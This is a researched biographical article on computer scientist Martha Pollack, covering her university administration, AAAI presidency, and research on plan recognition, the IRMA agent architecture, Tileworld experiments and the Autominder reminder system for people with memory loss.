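# Martha E. Pollack: AI planning researcher and president of Cornell University

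## Education, career and professional honours

Martha E. Pollack (born 1958) is an American computer scientist who worked on planning in artificial intelligence, the study of how a program can compute which actions, in which order, will reach a goal. She spent seven years at a research institute in California and nine at the University of Pittsburgh before moving in 2000 to the University of Michigan, where she became provost. She was president of Cornell University from April 2017 to June 2024 and has been on IBM's board of directors since 2019. As a scientist, she is known mainly for her work on agents (programs or robots that perceive their surroundings and choose actions to reach goals) that have too little time to reason through every option, and on software that reminds people with failing memory what they have to do that day.

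### From linguistics to planning

Pollack earned a bachelor's degree in linguistics from Dartmouth College in 1979, although Dartmouth had no linguistics department at the time. She had wanted to combine mathematics with anthropology. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Martha Pollack ’79*, she recalls that Hoyt Alverson, an anthropology professor, suggested linguistics instead, telling her, "You think very formally like a mathematician, but you're interested in people." He then helped her design the major. Most of her later research also combined formal thinking with an interest in people.

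She moved to the University of Pennsylvania for a master's degree (1984) and a doctorate (1986) in computer and information science. Her supervisors, Bonnie Webber and Barbara Grosz, studied how computers might take part in a conversation. Her thesis dealt with how a question-answering program can infer the plan behind a question.

At the time, planning looked like a problem about robots. Much of the field descended from STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 at SRI, the Californian institute that Pollack later joined. A planner of this kind starts from a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To push a box into the next room, for example, a robot must be beside the box and the door must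 be open. If the door is shut, opening it becomes another goal, with its own preconditions. The planner searches for a chain of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. The method relied on strong assumptions: only the agent's actions changed the world, every action worked as described, and there was no time limit on the search.

From the late 1970s, a number of language researchers applied planning methods to utterances, which they treated as actions meant to bring something about. On that view, a listener has to reason backwards from the observed action to the goal. A traveller who asks a railway clerk when the Montreal train leaves presumably wants to board it, so a helpful clerk mentions the platform too. Pollack entered the field through this kind of inference, called plan recognition. According to *Computer science professor honored*, in the University of Pittsburgh's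 *University Times*, she turned from language processing in the late 1980s to planning in "dynamic environments", settings that may change while the agent is still thinking. This meant giving up some of the assumptions that had made the older planners workable.

Pollack joined SRI International in 1985, a year before she finished her doctorate. The University of Michigan's *Regents Communication* (2013), a memo to the university's governing board on her proposed appointment as provost, lists her as a computer scientist at SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center and a senior researcher at the Center for the Study of Language and Information. Sources give either 1991 or 1992 as the end of her time at SRI, probably because, according to the memo, she was a senior computer scientist there from 1991 to 1992 but also became an associate professor at Pittsburgh in 1991.

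At Pittsburgh she received tenure in 1994, directed the university's Intelligent Systems Program from 1998 and became a full professor in 1999. She was also a fellow of its Center for the Philosophy of Science from 1993 to 2000. The fellowship fitted her earlier work in California with the philosopher Michael Bratman on what it is to have an intention.

### Administration at Michigan

Pollack joined Michigan's College of Engineering in 2000, when, she joked, "there were more professors named Igor than female professors" (The Cornell Daily Sun, *University of Michigan Provost Martha Pollack Tapped to Lead Cornell*, 2016). She received the Sarah Goddard Power Award for her efforts to improve the representation of women and underrepresented minorities in science and engineering, and the climate they worked in (University of Michigan, *Martha Pollack selected as next U-Michigan provost*).

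Her first administrative job at Michigan was associate chair for computer science and engineering, from 2004 to 2007, during which she reorganised the department of electrical engineering and computer science. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *University of Michigan Faculty Praises President-Elect Martha Pollack’s Performance*, Michael Wellman, a Michigan computer scientist who had known her for 25 years, says that she went to great lengths to find out what each group had at stake and that the resulting structure worked extremely well. The article collects tributes to a newly chosen president, so it is unlikely to include criticism, but Wellman had lived with the reorganisation for years.

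In 2007 Pollack became dean of the School of Information. Near the end of her deanship she published an essay on the future of such schools in the magazine *Interactions*, and in its title she credited "some junior faculty" with inspiring it. It was among her last publications as a working academic. The bibliographic listing *Martha E. Pollack* includes at least 86 papers, published between 1982 and 2010.

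In July 2010 Pollack became vice provost for academic and budgetary affairs. The vice provost was the provost's senior aide in setting budget policy and dividing money among the schools and colleges, and also led strategic assessments of them. She told the alumni magazine that her father had wondered how an academic was going to run a multi-billion-dollar budget. She replied that managing a budget "is all about resource allocation", which meant investing in the parts of the university that count most, and that she knew how to do this. Her answer may reflect her planning research, in which agents had to ration their limited time for reasoning, though she did not draw the comparison herself.

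President Mary Sue Coleman chose Pollack to succeed Philip Hanlon as provost, the student newspaper reported on 31 January 2013 (Calfas, Gringlas and Shahin, 2013, *Coleman appoints vice provost to fill Hanlon's role*). The provost is the university's chief academic officer and, at Michigan, also oversees the academic budget. The regents' memo proposed a term from 6 May 2013 to 30 June 2015, to cover what it described as a transition period. Pollack stayed until 31 January 2017, serving also under Coleman's successor, Mark Schlissel.

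Within six months, Pollack faced her hardest documented fight, over a plan to move Michigan's routine finance and personnel staff from individual departments into one shared centre. She was one of the plan's three executive sponsors, with the chief financial officer, Timothy Slottow, and the vice president for student life, E. Royster Harper. According to The University Record, the university's own newspaper, the centre would employ about 275 people in place of 325 existing positions, and nobody would lose a job because the university had left vacancies unfilled. The administration expected to save about $5 million a year, a modest sum beside the $265 million in recurring costs that Coleman, in *President Coleman’s statement regarding shared services*, said Michigan had already cut over a decade.

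On 1 November 2013, 19 department chairs and programme directors in the College of Literature, Science, and the Arts sent a letter of protest to Coleman, Pollack and three other senior officers, which The Michigan Daily (2013) obtained. The signatories' first complaint was that the administration should have consulted them earlier, and they also questioned the project's fairness and openness. In response, Coleman paused the design of the programme, but insisted that the question was how to share services, not whether to. The sponsors conceded that the university had communicated the change badly. In *University leaders to seek more input on shared services project*, Harper, Pollack and Slottow then promised new committees that would start work just after the new year. According to the summary in The University Record's *Human Resources* news list, dated 2 December, they would bring in faculty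 immediately to review the timetable and structure. The episode fits poorly with Wellman's description of an administrator who first finds out what everyone has at stake. Pollack shared responsibility for the plan with two colleagues, but hers was the office that answered for academic departments.

She seems to have done better with the students. Dave Schafer, president of Michigan's student government, told the Cornell paper that undergraduates worried about tuition had asked for a larger part in the budget process that determines it. Pollack responded by creating a Student Budget Advisory Committee, which Schafer credited with giving students a voice in the budget. Schlissel singled out her role in creating the Humanities Collaboratory, which supports team research in disciplines where scholars usually work alone. In an open letter as provost, Pollack also set up a committee of faculty,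 students and staff on inclusion and the campus climate. She asked it for some proposals that the university could carry out within one or two years and others that would take three to five.

### Awards, fellowships and boards

Pollack's early prizes included the Rubinoff Dissertation Prize and a Young Investigator award from the National Science Foundation. The most prestigious was the 1991 Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) presents to outstanding young AI scientists. Her award lecture explained what plans are useful for. The other winner that year was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who argued that robots could work largely without explicit plans.

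The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, made Pollack a fellow in 1996. The conference programme (AAAI, 1996) lists her among five people elected that year. The society looked for contributions sustained over a decade or more, and she had held her doctorate for exactly ten years.

In 2011 Pollack was elected a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main general society for computer scientists, and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which covers all the sciences. The Computing Community Consortium (2011) printed the ACM list that December, with a citation for her contributions to the design of planning systems and her service to the computing community. University of Michigan's *Thirteen U-M scientists and engineers named AAAS Fellows* (2011) shows that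 the AAAS announcement came out the same week. The AAAS citation is broader, covering computational models of rationality, the theory of discourse, reasoning about time, and assistive technology. Some sources date the fellowships to 2012, very likely because the ceremonies took place that year. AAAS scheduled its ceremony for 18 February 2012, and Harvard SEAS's *Computer scientist Margo Seltzer named 2011 ACM Fellow* gives 16 June 2012 for the ACM banquet.

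The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Pollack in 2022. Its member page, *Martha E. Pollack*, lists her under leadership, policy and communications rather than computer science, with educational and academic leadership as her specialty.

She also did a good deal of unpaid work for her field. As programme chair of IJCAI-97, the 1997 meeting of the conference that had given her its award, she was responsible for selecting the papers. From 2001 to 2005 she ran the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* as its editor-in-chief. She also served on the advisory committee for the National Science Foundation's computing directorate and on the board of the Computing Research Association.

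IBM (2018) announced her election to its board on 11 December 2018, during her second year at Cornell, with effect from 1 February 2019. She sits on the board's Executive Compensation and Management Resources Committee, which approves senior officers' pay and helps to oversee the succession to the chief executive, according to IBM's *Proxy Statement* (2026). On 28 April 2026 shareholders re-elected her for another year, with about 581 million votes in favour and 6.8 million against, according to IBM's *Current Report* (2026). She is also a trustee of the non-profit organisation ITHAKA, and in 2025 Dartmouth named her a Montgomery Fellow.

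### The AAAI presidency

Pollack sat on AAAI's council in the 1990s and became the society's president in July 2009, when it had 3,200 members, according to the University of Rochester (2009). Since 1985, AAAI has asked each president to serve six years: two as president-elect, two as president and two as past president.

She resigned as AAAI president in March 2010, after eight months. According to *AAAI Leadership Transition* (Pollack and Kautz, 2010), president-elect Henry Kautz took over her duties immediately and would hold them until that year's annual business meeting, when his own two-year term would begin a year early. Her predecessor, Eric Horvitz, agreed to stay on as past president for another year so that the post would not be vacant, and the society called an election for a new president-elect. The editorial's abstract gives no reason for her resignation.

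Pollack had no documented part in one of the field's early collective statements about long-term risk, which coincided with her short presidency of AAAI. It came from the association's Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which Horvitz, then president, convened in 2008 and chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel's main meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, before Pollack took office. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page lists 25 participants, including her former supervisor Barbara Grosz and her Michigan colleague Michael Wellman, but not Pollack.

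The interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, appeared in August, a month after Pollack became AAAI president. The panel was generally sceptical of both an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and a large-scale loss of human control. It proposed outreach to tell people how unlikely these outcomes were. But the members also agreed that more research into understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion, because technical work might then show how likely one was.

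Other parts of the report dealt with more immediate problems. The panel called for AI methods that protect privacy and for systems that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty to the people working with them. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learns about its victims over long periods and acts in secret, and it recommended defensive research before any such case was discovered. It also asked who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen harm, and how people would respond to machines that appear to care about them but do not.

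Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. They were careful to limit the parallel, writing that the biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of progress in their field somewhat disappointing. That description has not aged well, but the request for ways to verify what complex systems will do has held up much better.

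## Plans for agents with limited time to think

Pollack first studied how a listener infers a speaker's plan. In her dissertation, *Inferring Domain Plans in Question-Answering* (1986), she challenged the assumption in existing plan-recognition programs that the person asking a question and the system answering it have the same beliefs about what actions do. Their beliefs often differ, which is one reason people ask questions.

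### Questions that rest on a mistake

James Allen had built one of the earliest models of plan recognition in conversation. Under one typical rule, if a speaker wants some fact to be true, and that fact is a precondition of an action, the listener may infer that the speaker wants to perform the action. Allen's program used a single list of actions and preconditions for both speaker and listener. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, a conference paper from the same year as her dissertation, Pollack asked which of them is supposed to believe that the fact is a precondition. If only the listener believes it, the speaker may have a quite different purpose, and if the speaker does believe it, the listener needs a way to find that out.

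Her main example comes from computer mail. A user wants to stop Tom from reading the user's mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. Tom is not on the faculty, but he is the system manager, and file permissions do not apply to system managers. A program that only looks up the command will answer the question correctly, but Tom will still be able to read the file. If the program instead assumes that the user has the same information it does, it will find no plan behind the question, because the command won't keep Tom out. The user needs both the command and a warning that it won't stop Tom.

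To produce the warning, the system has to recognise a plan that will not work, so Pollack treated a plan as a state of mind rather than a recipe. By her definition, a person who has a plan to reach a goal through a set of actions believes that he can perform each action, that together they will achieve the goal, and that each has a role in doing so. He also intends to perform each action, intends it to play its role, and intends the whole set as his way of reaching the goal. The beliefs need not be true. Someone who means to ring the hospital and ask Kathy how she is feeling has a plan, even if Kathy went home this morning.

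With this definition, the system can find the mistake by comparing the beliefs it attributes to the user with its own. The user may be unable to perform one of the actions, for example because the computer has no "faculty-read only" setting. The system should then suggest another method. Or he may be able to perform the action, but it won't have the effect he expects, as with Tom. In that case the system should explain why his method fails.

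However, the definition is too broad. Suppose someone says that he wants to talk to Kathy and so needs to find out how to stand on his head. He has the required beliefs and intentions, so he has a plan under this definition, but a normal listener would be baffled rather than ready to correct him. Pollack therefore made the system look for a further belief that explains why the user expects the action to work. She wrote such beliefs in the form CGEN(α, γ, C), which means that doing α when condition C holds amounts to doing γ. In the mail example, α is restricting the file to a group, γ is keeping a given person out, and C is that the person is neither in the group nor the system manager.

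The system can now explain the user's mistake in two ways. He may know the whole rule but not that Tom is the manager, in which case the helpful reply is to tell him who Tom is. Or he may believe a simpler version of the rule that lacks the second part of C, and need to be told that permissions do not restrict managers. The question about headstands and telephone calls is still incoherent, because no such small change to the listener's beliefs connects the two.

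Pollack implemented the model in a program called SPIRIT, which could handle only a few key examples. It could not determine which facts were relevant, so it always gave the most complete answer it could. SPIRIT showed that the model could run, but not that it could handle the variety of real questions. Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, later found a gap in the theory because researchers had said little about what it means for one action to be part of another in a plan of this kind.

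Pollack had also deliberately left out of her definition how long a person stays committed to a plan, because the world seldom changes much while someone is answering a question. It can change much more while a robot is working.

### IRMA

Michael Bratman (1987) developed a philosophical theory in which intentions are parts of larger, incomplete plans that shape a person's later reasoning. Pollack and her SRI colleague David Israel worked with Bratman to turn this theory into a design for an agent, which they described in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). The design became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture.

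They started from a division of labour between two fields. AI planning dealt with means-end reasoning, or working out how to achieve a goal the agent has already adopted. Decision theory dealt with deliberation, or weighing competing options and choosing one. A real agent has to do both, and both take time. The longer it thinks, the more likely the world is to change and make its assumptions wrong. Older planners assumed that this problem did not arise, but IRMA uses the agent's existing plans to limit what it must think about next.

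These plans are partial. An agent may decide to buy a book on the way home without deciding which route to take or which credit card to use. This saves effort on details that may change, and it keeps options open. For example, an agent that plans to buy the book but has not committed to paying cash can still plan to spend all its cash on lunch.

A partial plan still has to become complete enough to carry out. The means-end reasoner looks at each unfinished plan and proposes ways of filling it in, such as going to the library or to the bookshop. It must do this at some point before it is too late for the plan to succeed. Because the agent has already decided to read the book, it can think about how to get the book rather than about everything else it might do that day.

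Other options come from the opportunity analyser, which responds to changes in the surroundings. They may be new ways to satisfy a desire or escape a threat, and they need not serve any existing plan.

Every option then goes to the compatibility filter, which checks it against the agent's plans. The filter must take much less computation than deliberation to be worth having. Bratman and colleagues suggested, for example, that it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. They were willing to accept a filter that was "leaky" (let through some conflicting options) or "clogged" (blocked some compatible ones).

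The agent deliberates about options that pass the compatibility filter, weighing them against any rivals and forming new intentions. It usually considers the other options no further. But the agent made its plans without full knowledge of the future, so it must sometimes reconsider them. A filter override therefore runs alongside the compatibility filter and contains conditions under which a conflicting option deserves attention anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent deliberates between it and the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the old intention.

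### Rosie, a cautious or bold robot

Bratman and colleagues used an imaginary robot called Rosie, which repairs computer equipment, to explore how easily the override should be triggered. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube because it expects the old one to be burnt out. They called the robot cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it carries on without reconsidering.

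In the first case, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. It reconsiders its plan and turns the contrast up, which saves a tube, so the caution is worthwhile. In the second case, the old tube is faulty but repairable. After a complicated comparison, Rosie decides to repair it, which is slightly better than replacing it, but the comparison takes more time than the improvement is worth. The result is worse still if the old tube is near the end of its life, because Rosie then makes the same comparison and returns to its original plan.

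To illustrate boldness, Bratman and colleagues imagined that Rosie finds a spare tube of a different type at the repair site and ignores it. If the tube Rosie brought is better, ignoring the spare does no harm. If the spare is slightly better and comparing the two would have been quick and harmless, Rosie should have stopped to think. But if the comparison would have kept it from important work, Rosie was right to continue with the inferior tube.

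No override can get every such case right, because it would have to know before any deliberation whether deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change. An agent that knew this could simply adopt the new option. A designer can instead choose a policy that suits the work the agent will do. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, although this will sometimes waste time. If the available tubes are nearly identical, it should ignore the choice between them and accept an occasional loss. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted thought but increases missed opportunities. Bratman and colleagues added that an agent might eventually adjust the sensitivity itself if it noticed too much of either.

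This was a specification rather than a working system. Its central claim was plausible, but how much an agent gains by ignoring options depends on how long the agent takes to think and how fast its environment changes, both of which can be measured.

### Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette set out to measure them in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Tileworld is a simulated grid containing an agent, tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent scores points by pushing tiles to fill the holes. Objects appear and disappear as it works. The experimenter controls how fast the world changes and how the agent reasons.

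To compare holes, the agent estimated the likely value, LV, of each:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2·dist(h, tᵢ))

Here h is the hole, score(h) is the points for filling it, a is the agent, and dist is the distance on the grid. The sum runs over the n tiles nearest to the hole, t₁ to tₙ, where n is the number of tiles needed. The factor of 2 is there because the agent must walk out to each tile and push it back. LV is therefore roughly the points per step of work.

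Suppose the agent is filling a hole worth 60 points at distance 4, using two tiles that lie 3 and 5 squares from the hole. The work is 4 + 6 + 10 = 20, so LV is 60/20 = 3. Then a hole worth 90 points appears at distance 10. It needs three tiles, which are 5, 8 and 12 squares from it, so the work is 10 + 10 + 16 + 24 = 60 and LV is only 90/60 = 1.5. The agent should keep filling the first hole.

The override skips this calculation and checks only whether the new hole's score exceeds the current one's by a set threshold, which is cruder but faster. The difference here is 30 points. With a threshold of 20, the agent stops to deliberate, compares 1.5 with 3 and carries on, like Rosie with the worn-out tube. With a threshold of 50, it ignores the new hole and saves the effort of deliberating. But the test takes no account of distance, so a threshold of 50 would also make the agent ignore a 90-point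 hole even if the hole and its tiles were right beside it.

Pollack and Ringuette ran three experiments at several speeds, giving each agent 30 trials of 5,000 ticks, the units of simulated time. The first was a baseline, and a human player completed 10 trials for comparison. In the second, they varied the override threshold from −100, at which nearly every new hole led to deliberation, to 100, at which almost none did. If IRMA's central claim held in Tileworld, a higher threshold should have helped as the world sped up and agents had less time.

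Filtering lowered the score at slow speeds, because the agent had plenty of time to think and the filter only made it miss good opportunities. At high speeds, where filtering should have helped most, it brought no net benefit. The third experiment biased the agent towards its existing intentions during deliberation, which had no clear effect either.

Pollack and Ringuette's explanation was that their agent deliberated too quickly for a filter to save much time, since computing LV takes only a few additions and a division. Tileworld also gave the agent few reasons to keep its commitments, because filling a hole was not a step towards a larger goal and abandoning one disrupted no other plans. The experiments therefore did not refute IRMA, but they showed that filtering does not always help, even in a fast-changing world.

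David Kinny and Michael Georgeff got clearer results in 1991 with a simplified Tileworld that had no tiles. The robot moved around a grid collecting points that appeared, disappeared and changed in value, and the experimenters could set how long planning took. Bold agents did best when planning was slow, while cautious ones could do better when planning was quick and the world changed fast. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion published with Pell and other colleagues, Georgeff concluded that an agent should commit to its plans but reconsider them at crucial moments. He noted that even a program that never reconsiders beats one that replans at every change when the world changes slowly, but soon falls behind when change is rapid.

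These results fit the explanation that deliberation had taken too little time in the original Tileworld. But they support only commitment in general, because Kinny and Georgeff did not test IRMA's particular combination of a filter and an override.

Small simulated worlds were controversial. Hanks, Pollack and Cohen (1993) ended their survey, *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures*, with a debate among themselves. Steve Hanks warned that researchers might end up solving the problems of their simulations instead of the problems the simulations stood for. Pollack defended small, controlled experiments as a way to understand systems too complicated to study whole, and Paul Cohen discussed how far the results of such experiments generalise. Tileworld gives some support to both sides. Its first results depended on an artificially easy kind of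 deliberation, as Hanks might have feared, but others could change one feature and see what happened because the world was so simple.

### Robots without plans

Some researchers thought plans themselves were the problem. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) argued that an agent can act in an organised way without executing a plan the way a computer executes a program. They compared using a plan to following another person's instructions, which leave much to work out on the spot.

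Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who shared the 1991 award with Pollack, argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), a paper he prepared for the award, that the design of conventional computers had pushed AI towards a model of thought quite unlike intelligence in living things. His *New Approaches to Robotics* described the alternative of using networks of simple elements that connect sensing closely to action. He said that such robots had demonstrated plans and goals without the traditional machinery. These robots spend little time thinking, so they have little need for a way to limit it.

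Pollack published her own award lecture as *The Uses of Plans* (1992). In it, and in her other work from the IRMA paper onwards, she argued that plans help an agent do more than choose its next action. The agent can also use a plan to decide what to ignore and what to treat as settled when making other decisions. Much of the case for reactive agents was aimed at planners that computed a full sequence of actions and then executed it, which Pollack had also criticised.

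This answer does not refute Brooks. Pollack's argument has much less force for a robot that can do its job by responding to what is in front of it, such as crossing a room without hitting the furniture, because the robot has no deliberations for a plan to cut short. The argument is strongest for work in which present choices have to fit around later ones. Someone who has to attend a meeting and then collect a child from school, for example, must take account of things that no sensor will show until it is too late.

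### Belief, desire and intention

IRMA belongs to a family of designs known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) models. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires it would like to satisfy, and intentions it has committed to. Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that some decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needed all three, while sociologists and researchers who studied groups of agents doubted that three were enough.

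By the time of the 1998 panel, BDI was perhaps the best-known model of its kind, and its applications included fault diagnosis for the space shuttle. But the organisers asked whether it had become dated, since its principles went back to the mid-1980s and did not specifically address learning or dealing with other agents.

Pollack first distinguished three things that people tended to conflate. The broadest is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent in terms of its beliefs, desires and intentions. A narrower one is what she called "Bratman's Claim", that rational agents focus on the intentions they already have and tend not to fully consider conflicting options. IRMA models embody that claim, but someone who rejects it can still find BDI models useful. The third is the Procedural Reasoning System, a programming environment for building agents, whether or not they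 follow Bratman's Claim. Success with that system is therefore not automatically evidence for IRMA.

She chose to defend only the IRMA models. She replied that Bratman's Claim did not have to explain learning and social behaviour. It only had to be compatible with some theory that did, and she saw no evidence that it wasn't. This is a fair defence of the claim, but it offers little help to an engineer who needs an agent that learns. She also said commitment might be one of many mechanisms for reducing the number of options, a more modest position than the one the critics were attacking.

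Pollack was more critical of the field's priorities. Researchers had paid a lot of attention to when an agent should revise its intentions, and much less to the other reasoning an IRMA agent must do. It has to judge a new option in light of its existing plans, since a trip to the bookshop takes little extra effort if the agent is going to walk past it anyway. She was working on this problem with the philosopher John Horty. The agent must also find means to new ends that fit what it already intends. And it must decide when to add detail to a partial plan, because if it does so too early, the filter will exclude options it should have kept. As far as she knew, nobody had investigated when to add detail, even though the IRMA paper had made partial plans central to the design ten years earlier. She wanted algorithms that people could use, and thought formal theories would have little impact unless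 they supported such algorithms.

*There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999) grouped these tasks, along with monitoring the surroundings and coordinating with other agents, under the name "plan management". Pollack and Horty were also building a system to try out their techniques on a realistic problem. Pollack's best-known application, which came later, managed the plans of people with memory loss, whose days had to fit around meals, medicines and appointments.

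## Autominder, a reminder system for people with memory loss

A nurse gave Pollack the idea for her best-known application. At a meeting about how AI might help older people, the nurse explained that many of them struggle to keep track of what they have to do each day. Pollack recalls in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Don't Forget Your Meds, Humanoid* that she knew how "to model and monitor the execution of plans", which was what these people found hard.

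Her work became part of the Nursebot project, which began in 1998 and brought together researchers from Michigan, Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon. The Carnegie Mellon team built Pearl, a mobile robot with a touch screen and a synthesised voice. Pollack's group at Michigan wrote Autominder, the software that determined what Pearl reminded people about. Autominder is a cognitive orthotic, a device or program that helps a person compensate for weakened memory or attention. Pollack designed it for people with mild to moderate impairment, who can still carry out everyday tasks but forget to do them.

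### The trouble with alarms

Most reminder systems of the time worked like alarm clocks that a caregiver set in advance. *Autominder* (Pollack, Brown and colleagues, 2003) describes a forgetful woman with incontinence who should use the toilet every three hours and is due a reminder at 11:00. At 10:40 she goes to the bathroom by herself. An alarm clock would still go off at 11:00, when she has no need to go, and again at 14:00, 20 minutes late. Autominder cancels the 11:00 reminder and makes the next visit due at about 13:40. If her favourite television programme runs from 13:30 to 14:00, it can remind her at 13:25 instead.

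More frequent alarms would cause other problems. A woman who has just sat down after taking her medicine will not want to get up again to use the toilet. And if the device always reminds her first, she gets no chance to remember on her own, so a device meant to preserve her independence may reduce it. One earlier product, PEAT, used AI planning and could adjust the day's schedule, but it gave a reminder for every activity and relied on the user to report what she had done.

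### Keeping the plan up to date

Autominder's first component, the Plan Manager, stores the user's day. A caregiver draws up the plan with the user by choosing ready-made pieces, such as breakfast, and adding times. The program represents the result as a disjunctive temporal problem (DTP), a set of timing constraints for which it must find a consistent schedule. Each constraint has this form:

x₁ − y₁ ≤ b₁ or x₂ − y₂ ≤ b₂ or … or xₙ − yₙ ≤ bₙ

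Each x and y is a point in time, usually the start or end of an activity, and each b is a number of minutes. At least one of the alternatives must hold. The "or" allows for choices, such as watching the news at 18:00 or 23:00, and for activities that cannot overlap but can happen in either order.

Suppose the user has to take medicine at home between 14:00 and 15:00. Let r be midnight and m the moment she takes the medicine. Since 14:00 is 840 minutes after midnight and 15:00 is 900, the plan contains two constraints:

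r − m ≤ −840

m − r ≤ 900

She then arranges to leave for a bridge game at 14:30, which is minute 870. Let s be the time she leaves and e the time she gets home. She can't take the medicine while she is out, so the Plan Manager adds another constraint:

m − s ≤ 0 or e − m ≤ 0

This means that she takes the medicine either before she leaves or after she returns. If the game keeps her out past 15:00, taking it after she returns would exceed the original plan's limit of minute 900. She then has to take it before she leaves, between 14:00 and 14:30, so m can be at most 870. The change may also affect the rest of the day. If the medicine must come at least two hours after a meal, she now has to finish lunch by 12:30 rather than 13:00.

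To find a schedule, the program picks one alternative from each constraint and checks whether they can all be satisfied at once. If they can't, it tries another combination. Every two-way choice can double the number of combinations, so large problems may take very long to solve. But one person's day is a small problem. Pollack (2002) reports in *Planning Technology for Intelligent Cognitive Orthotics* that the solver she had developed with her student Ioannis Tsamardinos nearly always took less than a second on plans of about 30 actions. It also returned ranges instead of exact times. In the example, the user doesn't have to take her medicine at exactly 14:10, so the program leaves the whole half-hour open, much as an IRMA agent leaves the details of its plans open.

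The Plan Manager could tighten a plan but not loosen it, so if the bridge game was cancelled, the medicine would still be due by 14:30. It also chose the first consistent schedule it found, which might not be the safest. For example, planning to watch the 18:00 news is safer than planning to watch at 23:00, because someone who misses the earlier programme can still watch the later one.

### Working out what the user has done

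The Client Modeler estimates which activities the user has completed, based on sensor reports, the time and any reminders already given. It uses Bayesian networks, which link events by probabilities and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. When the woman in the earlier example enters the bathroom at 10:40 and stays for a few minutes, the probability that she has used the toilet rises. If it passes a set threshold, Autominder treats the visit as done and updates the plan. If it falls in a middle range, Autominder may ask her.

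In the networks usually used to follow events over time, what happens next depends only on the present situation. This doesn't work when lunch comes three to four hours after breakfast, because the program also has to track when breakfast was. Pollack's group therefore linked two networks, one for causes and effects and one for timing. The combination had worked in practice, but the group had not proved that its inferences were correct, and they were developing a method whose correctness they could prove.

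The sensors were probably a more serious weakness. Pearl's sensors reported only which room the user was in, so they could not distinguish washing hands in the bathroom from using the toilet. The group suggested adding sensors to pill bottles, the refrigerator and the toilet flush.

### Choosing when to speak

The reminder generator has four aims: to make sure the user knows about her planned activities, to keep her and her caregiver satisfied, to avoid making her day less efficient, and to avoid making her over-reliant on reminders. Reminding her of everything at the earliest possible time would be easy, but it would not serve all four aims, which can conflict. If the program waits, she may remember on her own, but she may also be late with something important. Pollack's 2002 list of aims explicitly included getting essential activities done. The 2003 list does not, but the program still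 rejects any set of reminders that leaves out a critical activity such as taking medicine.

The generator starts with a reminder for every activity at its earliest time, then applies rules to produce variations. One rule drops reminders for unimportant activities that the user seldom forgets. Another moves a reminder to the time by which she usually does the activity, so that she has a chance to do it unprompted. A third spreads out similar reminders, such as eight reminders to drink water. The generator discards variations that conflict with the plan and scores the others on the number, timing and spacing of their reminders. It then applies the rules to the best variation, and repeats the process until the score is high enough or the user's situation changes.

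Pollack's group wrote the rules and the scoring by hand, and neither changed as a user's memory got worse. In a 2005 survey for *AI Magazine*, Pollack called this perhaps the method's most important limitation. Her group was also trying reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, but had tested it only on simulated users.

### What the tests could show

The first test of the reminder generator also used simulated people. The group modelled eight patterns of behaviour, which differed in how likely the person was to act without a reminder and to respond to one. They combined each pattern with four reminder strategies: reminding at the earliest possible time, at the latest possible time, at random, and by Autominder's method. They ran two cases of each of the 32 combinations. Nursing faculty at the University of Pittsburgh then looked at charts of the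 results and rated them against the four aims.

Results were mixed in the simpler case, where activities did not affect one another, but Autominder's strategy was clearly better in the more realistic case. This is some evidence that the scoring matched professional judgement, but the judges were involved in the Nursebot project, and the alternatives were crude. A simulated person can't become dependent on reminders, so the test could measure only what nurses thought about over-reliance, not whether Autominder prevented it.

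In June 2001 the team took an earlier version, running on Pearl, to the Longwood retirement community in Oakmont, Pennsylvania. They wanted to find out whether the robot and the reminder software would work together, and whether older people would accept them. The test succeeded on both counts, and residents and staff were enthusiastic. Pollack and colleagues acknowledged that the residents were volunteers, and that people who found such technology intimidating would not have signed up. The test wasn't designed to show whether the reminders reduced forgetting.

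By 2005 the group had run preliminary tests with older adults and people with traumatic brain injuries, but had not completed a systematic study of whether Autominder worked. The test versions had no sensors, so users tapped the screen when they finished an activity, which Pollack called a temporary approach. Without sensors, Autominder lacked much of what set it apart from PEAT, and people with poor memories had to remember to report each activity.

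### The case she made to the Senate

On 27 April 2004, Pollack testified before the US Senate Special Committee on Aging. She brought the robot Pearl but did not run it, because calibrating it to a new room took too long. According to the hearing record, *Assistive Technologies for Independent Aging* (2004), she said that Pearl had cost close to $100,000 and would not be in people's homes soon. She expected cheaper devices to reach homes first, and Autominder could already run on a handheld computer.

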